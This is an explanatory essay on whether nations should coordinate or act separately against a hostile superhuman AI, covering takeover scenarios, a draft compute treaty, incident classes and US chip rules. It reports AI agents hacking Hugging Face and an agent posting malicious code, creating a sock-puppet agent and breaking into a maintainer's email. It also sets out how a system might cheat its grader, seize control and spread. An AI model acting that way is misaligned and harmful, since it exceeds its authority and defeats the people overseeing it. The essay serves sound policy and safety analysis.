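# How Human Societies Could Respond to a Stronger AI Adversary: Global Coordination or Separate National Action

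## What a stronger AI adversary would be, and what the options are

A stronger AI adversary is an AI system, or many copies of one, that pursues aims against people's interests and outmatches them in the skills that would decide a conflict. Nobody has built one. But the largest AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human expert, and some researchers close to that work think people could lose control of such systems within a few years. The systems could then be running in dozens of countries, while the people trying to stop them would be divided among some 200 states and competing companies.

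Those states could mount a coordinated response, acting under a shared plan with agreed triggers and duties, or a fragmented one, in which each state and company decides alone what to do and what to disclose. A shared plan takes a long time to negotiate and requires some trust between rivals, and a mistake in it affects everyone. Separate action is quicker to start, but a system that one country removes from its machines may keep running in a neighboring country.

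### Rogue AI, loss of control and human enemies

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. It need not be strong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and code. These agents were rogue but nowhere near being an AI adversary. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the harm from that and similar events as "very small-scale", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

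Loss of control is an event in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers on AI use the phrase more loosely. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions to a forecaster's worry that humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. In one, an OpenAI employee complained that some people mean human extinction by this and others something as mild as a gradual loss of influence. The narrow definition above is the useful one for planning, because a loss of control can be local and brief, and what people do next then matters a great deal.

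A human enemy who uses AI is a different problem from an AI adversary. A government that sends a thousand hacking agents against a rival's power grid has a capital, a budget and officials who want to survive, so the rival can threaten it or bargain with it. The government can also call off its agents, whereas nobody can call off an AI adversary. However, the victim may not know which of the two it faces, since the malicious code can look the same either way. If an AI adversary had human helpers, it would be even harder to distinguish from a human enemy.

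### How a takeover could unfold

Christiano gave the most prominent recent account of such a conflict in three public talks in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, advertised in AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But he gave the lectures in his own name, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in his introduction to the transcript.

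Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today. A president who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. People might survive a takeover, but Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would die during the transition or soon after.

His story starts in training, where developers reward a model for high scores and the model sometimes finds that cheating is the quickest way to get one. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, some models learn to cheat less visibly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) paraphrases the next step: on a hard enough task, the best option may be to seize the grading process itself, and from then on the main obstacle is the people who might notice and undo this. El Diario de Sonora's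 *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports the rest of the sequence. The system gains control of one company, spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and the process accelerates until people no longer decide anything important. The account assumes very little malice, because the system at first seeks control only to protect its score.

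There is some evidence for the early steps. In Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course, and mainly lacked agents that treated humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over fully. Christiano described another case in which an agent did treat a human as an obstacle, on a small scale. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete its task. A human maintainer stood in the way. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, the agent then created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and the first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

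Nobody has observed the later steps, from one company to many and then to governments. thezvi, who shares most of Christiano's worry, lists places where the chain could break. The system might collect its reward and have no further use for control, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible or too expensive to undo. He also suspects that the snowball is the step many readers do not believe. The evidence so far gives them little reason to change their minds, because both of these episodes stopped well short of it.

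### How likely it is, and who disagrees

Christiano says he has no quantitative model or class of past events to reason from, so his estimates are opinions. He puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can and in the easiest way they can. He expects them to go slower and hopes the probability is much lower, but he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive within that year if nobody slows down.

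In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, figures that Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) takes from the technology site Gizmodo. His one-year estimate therefore more than doubled in two months, if both estimates describe the same event. His reasons were that he thought AI had done more for mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and that he had raised his odds of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from a half to about two thirds, based on data he called low-confidence. The change may be a fair response to new evidence, but it also makes the number a poor basis for precise calculations.

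Other researchers dispute the premise on different grounds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity disappears, as Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about its risks. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity of power. He argues that any system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will keep improving and at some point surpass humans.

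Alexander's reply does not refute the point about experiment. A cleverer system may still have to wait for a laboratory result or for an official to answer its message. But an AI adversary only needs an advantage in the skills that decide the contest, not in every skill, and Pinker's objection does not rule out such an advantage.

Some writers distrust the numbers altogether. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but warns against dismissing the fears. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls such forecasts guesses in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), though she suspects that a study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts comes closer to the truth. Its participants put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The gap between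 that and Christiano's figures is smaller than it looks, because he is estimating a takeover, which some or most people might survive. States prepare for floods and wars at odds well below 10% a year, so the question of how to respond still matters under most of these objections, though not if the event is impossible.

### What the system would have, and what it would still need

Christiano argued in his second lecture that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that are better than the best humans at everything and much faster (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Speed would matter because a cabinet needs hours to meet and an alliance may need days, and a fast enough system could finish an operation in that time.

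Copying might matter more, because a country needs over twenty years to raise and train an engineer, while anyone with a trained model's file and enough chips can start another thousand copies the same day. The copies might also act together. In an older interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that many safety schemes rely on one AI to police another, and that they fail if all the systems would gain from a takeover and move at the same moment.

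Hacking would give the system money, information and the use of other people's computers. Persuasion would get people to do what the system could not do itself. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano expects it to "play off humans with conflicting goals". Control of machines, from drones and robots to factories and power stations, would let a system that had succeeded on computer networks use physical force as well. That advantage is probably the furthest off, since people still do most physical work.

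An AI adversary's copies would need compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on, and data centres need constant electricity. A few firms make the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that a single Dutch company builds. People lay the cables, repair the cooling and drive the lorries. An adversary that wrecked the economy early would cut off its own supplies.

People would have the advantage over the AI only if countries acted together to withhold electricity, chips and labour. Shulman's list of takeover methods includes offering technology to countries that collaborate, and one country with power stations, chips and willing workers might be enough to make everyone else's refusal pointless. People would also depend on the data centres the AI uses, because hospitals, banks and armies use them too. The AI's dependence on people would shrink as robots improved.

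### Three stages, five options

The options change with time. Before an AI adversary exists, governments can find out who has the chips to train one, and they have months or years to negotiate. But the danger is still a forecast, and they have little motive to give anything up. Christiano would slow AI development immediately, until companies and governments have built the means to slow it later. Gibbs quotes him as saying this would mean "not training GPT-7".

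During the first incidents, AI systems deceive their overseers or break out of tests, but people can still shut the systems down. The events of 2026 belong to this stage. The evidence is partial, and the company that holds most of it has commercial reasons not to share it. After a system has spread, copies run on computers in many countries, and no single government can reach them all.

Nobody will announce the move from one stage to the next. thezvi distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from the moment a takeover becomes visible. The point of no return could come first, and a government waiting for unmistakable proof could then act too late.

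| Option | What it involves | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep anyone from building or releasing an AI adversary | Nearly all states and companies able to build one |
| Deter | Threaten a rival with heavy costs if it develops AI recklessly | One strong state, if its rivals believe the threat |
| Contain | Cut the system off from chips, networks and money | One state while the system is on its soil; nearly all once it has spread |
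| Endure | Protect power, water, hospitals and networks, and keep manual controls | Each state for itself; a coalition for shared supplies |
| Bargain | Offer the system something in return for restraint | One group for a deal of its own; nearly all for terms that bind everyone |

Containment is the clearest example of the harm done by delay, because the number of governments that must act rises from one to nearly all. A single state's attempt at prevention fails if another state continues development. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is a version of this in which the US government decides that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology.

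The deterrence in the table is aimed at governments. To deter the AI system itself, people would have to threaten something it valued and could not protect. Endurance gives people more time but does not remove the adversary. Bargaining, unlike prevention, is too easy for a few groups to do alone. One group could make a separate deal that leaves the others to face the adversary by themselves, and nobody could force the system to keep its side.

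### Allies, free-riders and culprits

Political scientists say that states are balancing when they arm or join with others against the strongest power, and bandwagoning when they side with it for safety or a share of the gains. Britain balanced in July 1941, when it signed an agreement with the Soviet Union three weeks after Germany invaded that country. Italy bandwagoned in June 1940, when it joined Germany's war as France was close to defeat. Both governments knew who the strong power was and had some idea of what it wanted, whereas people facing an AI system might not know either.

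Free-riding is benefiting from a common defence without paying for it. A country would be free-riding if it let other countries fund the monitoring of data centres and then relied on their warnings.

Attribution is working out who or what caused an attack, and whether anyone intended it. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017, and that December the US government, whose investigators were looking for human culprits, publicly blamed North Korea. In Christiano's scenario, an AI system deliberately creates confusion, so that an ordinary person cannot tell whether the cause is the AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company doing so. Balancing is the first option this confusion would weaken, because governments can hardly combine against a power they cannot identify.

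### Four positions and five questions

Supporters of one coordinated response want states to agree in advance on what would trigger action and what each state must then do, because a system that survives in one country could threaten people in every other. Those who put national action first want each government to secure its own companies, data centres and networks now, without waiting for a treaty that may never come. Advocates of deterrence between rivals expect fear of sabotage or punishment to keep each state from pursuing a reckless project, even when states don't trust each other. Supporters of many separate defences argue that varied, independent protections have no single point of failure and no single authority that an adversary could capture.

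Five questions divide them:

1. Could one state stop a rogue AI that has spread beyond its borders?
2. Would a warning from the first country or company to see the danger reach the others in time?
3. Would some states or groups exploit the chaos, by attacking a rival or making a separate deal?
4. Do rivals combine against a common danger, or does each wait for the others to pay?
5. Would pooling, which means putting money, compute, staff or knowledge under joint use or joint control, make people stronger, and who would control the pool?

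## The case for one coordinated response

If a hostile AI system can copy itself, a country that shuts down every copy within its borders is safe only until another arrives from abroad. Containment would therefore depend on the least careful country. Supporters of a coordinated response conclude that prevention and containment both require cooperation from nearly every government whose territory holds the chips such a system needs.

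Separate national efforts could fail even if each one is likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty countries have enough compute to host an AI adversary, and that each has a 95% chance of keeping it out. If those chances are independent, the probability that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A country that made its own defences perfect would raise that only to 38%. Now suppose that one of the twenty is careless and has only a 50% chance. The probability that all twenty succeed falls to 19%, and bringing the careless country up to the standard of the others would nearly double it. So even a rich state that cared only about its own safety would have a reason to pay for another country's inspectors.

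Countries run much of the same software, so real failures would not be independent. A copy of the AI in a country with few chips could also do less than a copy in a country with many. The calculation is therefore a better argument for joint action among the states with large data centres than for a treaty among all 200 countries.

Prevention by a single state has the same weakness. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

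The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also argues that one country's rules cannot constrain AI effectively and that no country can escape the effects. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the group that produced the report. Its figures support the argument only weakly. Of the 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, only 322, or 3%, were cross-border attacks affecting several member states. An AI adversary would have more reason than an ordinary criminal to spread widely, but this is an inference, since nobody has seen such a system.

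### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed plan for coordinated prevention, a draft treaty with commentary on each article. The institute expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which the four think could take decades. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium, modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

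The 2025 draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a new model will meet that definition. The draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP), which inspectors can count.

| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site, and may see the code and data |
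| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The 10²⁴ ceiling is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computation to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, since many of the files are public and nobody could recall them. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level they considered dangerous because they expected training methods to improve before any treaty took effect.

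Inspectors can enforce a limit on operations only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. At a realistic rate of use, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unregistered cluster of that size would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

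States would search for chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Governments would also monitor new chips from the factory onwards. This is more practical because so few firms are involved. TSMC of Taiwan alone makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

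After finding the chips, inspectors would have to check how people were using them. The draft would allow permanent inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, and reruns of a sample of the declared work. Slow cables between chips could also help, because training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one. If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

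The most intrusive part of the draft concerns research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which is close to the level where monitoring begins. The chip limits would then protect very little, so the draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place US and Chinese auditors inside the organisations most likely to break the rules.

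A council would run the treaty, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that managed the inspections. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states could join the council if the existing members agreed.

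States that joined could keep their AI chips under supervision, while those that refused would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. If a state outside the agreement went ahead with a dangerous project, members would use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and as a last resort could disrupt the project themselves. Advocates of deterrence would make such disruption central to the plan.

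The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology. They admit the treaty might not last that long. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere would have to decide whether the treaty still protected them or was holding them back.

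### Joint action after control is lost

A ban on training does nothing about a system that has already escaped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes matching the response after an escape to the incident's severity. It distinguishes hostile systems, which adapt to whatever people do, from accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for anyone to intervene.

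| Class | What stopping it requires | Against a hostile system | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, at most in one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the affected machines | Automatic off-switches, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on important infrastructure | Cutting off networks and compute, with a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders, separation of national networks |
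| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

The measures against accidents resemble the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. They work automatically and are easy to reverse, so governments could introduce many of them now with little political difficulty. The measures against a hostile system need higher-level authorisation each time, and officials should keep them in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Class 2 would cut off electricity, water and medical supplies for perhaps billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity was about to lose control altogether.

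He expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that one data centre can't contain will probably involve copies in many places, so there may be no stage in which only two or three sites need attention. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 belongs at or below the bottom of the scale, since people could still shut the agents down. A government that had practised only on incidents of that size would be poorly prepared for the next class.

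Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a system from eliminating it. A hostile system might leave dormant copies behind and start again when people reconnected their networks. This risk is a strong argument for coordination, although he does not develop it. If ten countries cut their networks and one reconnected early because its businesses were losing money, the system could recover there and spread back to the other nine. The countries would need to agree on when to reconnect as well as when to disconnect.

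His framework doesn't explain how they would reach that agreement. He sets geopolitics aside, noting only that responding to a system spread across the world would require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, addresses part of this gap in *Breaking the deadlock*, arguing that governments should draft agreements now for use in a crisis. Scher and colleagues likewise want measures ready for when leaders become willing to act. A shutdown plan would have to be written in advance for ministers to sign it in the week after a disaster, when they might accept a plan they would never sign in a quiet year.

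### What governments and companies had agreed by November 2026

The agreements that existed by late 2026 were much weaker than either of these plans. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, and the Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed its members. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports the French presidency's claim that the resulting declaration was the first to combine commitments by AI companies to promote a coordinated international response.

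Copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the text is still open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both lists. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

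The companies promised to install mechanisms to "shut down model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This is the closest the declaration comes to an emergency plan, and it is useful because a system could escape from a company's own training run before the public had heard of it. But the words "within their control" exclude a copy running on someone else's computers, which is the case where one country depends on another. The clause also sets no threshold for a shutdown, so each company would decide when an incident was serious enough.

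The signatories support rapid alert systems and want to agree on how to classify serious incidents. They promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and did not create a new body for this work. They also promised to publish non-sensitive test results and give whistleblowers confidential channels. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include verification among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits the word from the same sentence.

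Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or system of sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. It also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Stanciuc adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The signatories have agreed to test models and share information, but each remains free to decide what to do about the results. By the definitions used here, the response is better informed but still fragmented. Britain intends to raise AI again when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

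### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

Any coordinated plan fails if a member can cheat without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit they propose is 16 chips, which is well inside the difficult range.

By the draft's figures, 16 H100s need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, so 1,000 of them would need about twelve days. A state that hid one such cluster could break the rule before inspectors had time to act. However, the limit is deliberately cautious. A training run a hundred times larger would occupy the same cluster for more than three years, during which a technician might talk or an intelligence agency might notice the electricity use. Enforcers could therefore miss a small violation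 and still have a fair chance of detecting a large one, provided that nobody finds a way to train a powerful model with much less compute.

That proviso is the reason for the research ban, which is also the hardest part to verify. A data centre has a physical site and electricity records that inspectors can check, but an idea for a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's notes. Scher and colleagues reply that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so officials could keep in contact with most of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the same draft treaty to examine how such checks might work, but does not try to settle which research should be illegal, and inspectors would need to know that before they could start. The proposals for tracking large numbers of chips look workable, whereas the research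 checks would probably catch organised programmes and miss small groups.

### States that refuse to join

The usual precedent for such a treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these four failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive one with superintelligence, so their plan has to work better than the treaty they modelled it on.

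Scher and colleagues would pressure holdouts through the supply chain for AI chips, which they consider relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. If the United States and China controlled the export of AI chips and the equipment to make them, they could offer every other state a choice between supervised chips and none. This is a good way to bring in most countries, but it assumes that the two strongest AI powers lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to stop. Neither had signed even the voluntary Paris declaration by the day after the meeting.

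The two powers might also want different kinds of coordination. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto each and press other countries to join by denying them chips. The World Internet Conference report, whose writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. China would presumably mind such controls less if it helped to run them. Smaller states might object more, since they would be inspected but have no vote on the council.

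### Whether there is enough time

START, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation, even though both countries already knew how to count missiles. An AI treaty would also need new inspection methods. Scher and colleagues think devices built into chips could eventually allow remote monitoring, but they expect good versions to take two to five more years. If Christiano is right that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, a treaty that took as long as START would probably come too late.

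Proponents answer that governments can act before they finish the whole treaty. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions as political support grows. They believe states could locate the large data centres within days or weeks of deciding to do so. Christiano's preference for slowing down immediately follows similar reasoning, since each month of slower progress would leave more time to negotiate the rest. But the first steps restrict nobody, and the Paris declaration shows that states and companies can take several of them without committing to the next.

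Delay also changes what a treaty would have to cover. Scher and colleagues focused theirs on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once a model was dangerous merely to run, governments would have to monitor every use of it, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. This did not make them superintelligent, but it weakens the case for letting people run every older model without close supervision. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need to cover how people use AI as well as how they train it, and the 2025 draft has few rules on use.

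## The case for national action first

National governments would have to enforce an AI treaty. Inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre only with the Chinese government's permission, and a US company would switch off its chips because a US court could punish it for refusing. Those who favour starting with national action want governments to use these powers now and negotiate later, if at all.

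States have laws, budgets and security services. The UN Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but it relies on its members to carry them out. A government can issue an order within days, whereas a treaty can take years. Supporters of national action first also doubt that rivals would keep an agreement, and they expect the country with the best AI to be best able to defend itself against a dangerous AI.

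Fist, Khan and colleagues make a version of this argument in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They believe that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to move resources on a large scale from risky research to defence. They also expect every country to have a strong incentive to break an agreement, because more powerful AI would bring economic and military advantages. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for detecting violations. But Fist, Khan and colleagues admit that the US government is short of capacity too, and recommend giving CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year.

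Supporters disagree about how to use that authority. The Trump administration wants US companies to stay ahead under light supervision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without losing the lead over China. Others focus on planning for an emergency at home, which doesn't require a lead.

### The Trump administration and the White House accord

Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). SI stands for superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its bad elements carefully. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes an earlier remark that "whoever wins AI wins".

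The best-known proposal for a world AI body came from China. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit and that Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. A US government that regards AI as a contest with China was never likely to join, but it does work with allies. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

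At home, the administration's main safety measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

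The accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers requires a company to tell the government about an incident. Outside auditors might catch faults that a company in a hurry would miss, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors with different standards. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories say only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The strongest argument for national action is that a state can compel companies to obey, but the government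 chose not to do so here.

### The chip rules of November 2026

The administration has used its legal power more firmly on chips. Since October 2023, US rules had barred exports of advanced chips for companies based in China, even when the chips went to a third country. But the rules did not expressly address whether a Chinese company could rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand for rented chips, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips.

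On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close the gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, if a data centre starts using them for such customers. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, officials presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

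The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US companies that file reports. Singapore had signed the supply-chain declaration with the United States one day earlier.

These controls would be less effective against a rogue AI than against a Chinese competitor. By the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 750 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, so a Chinese company could rent enough computing power for a forbidden training run without anyone needing a licence. The checks also concern who owns a customer, so an escaped system could pass them by renting chips through a front company in Ireland or Canada, although the records might help investigators find it later.

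This rule only partly supports the claim that governments can act in days. It was due to take effect three days after its release, with public comments to follow, which is faster than any treaty could, but the gap it closed dated from 2023. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the Commerce Department to issue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as evidence of a split between agencies and also questions the rule's legal basis. The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such sales. It now maintains that the ban has applied since 2023, but a court might disagree.

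Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the broader strategy on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* paraphrases him as saying that US companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. His argument concerns human enemies who use AI, so it does not show that a lead would protect Americans from a system that had escaped from an American company. Bessent also confirmed that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence, but said it was ordering few while it developed its own chips.

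### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei agrees with the administration about China but disagrees about how fast AI should advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because, as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more skilful version of the swarm that hacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

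He does not want to halt training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

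In the same essay, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants more protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Two months later the chip rule gave him much of what he had asked for on remote access.

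*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Some US politicians would accept that risk. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

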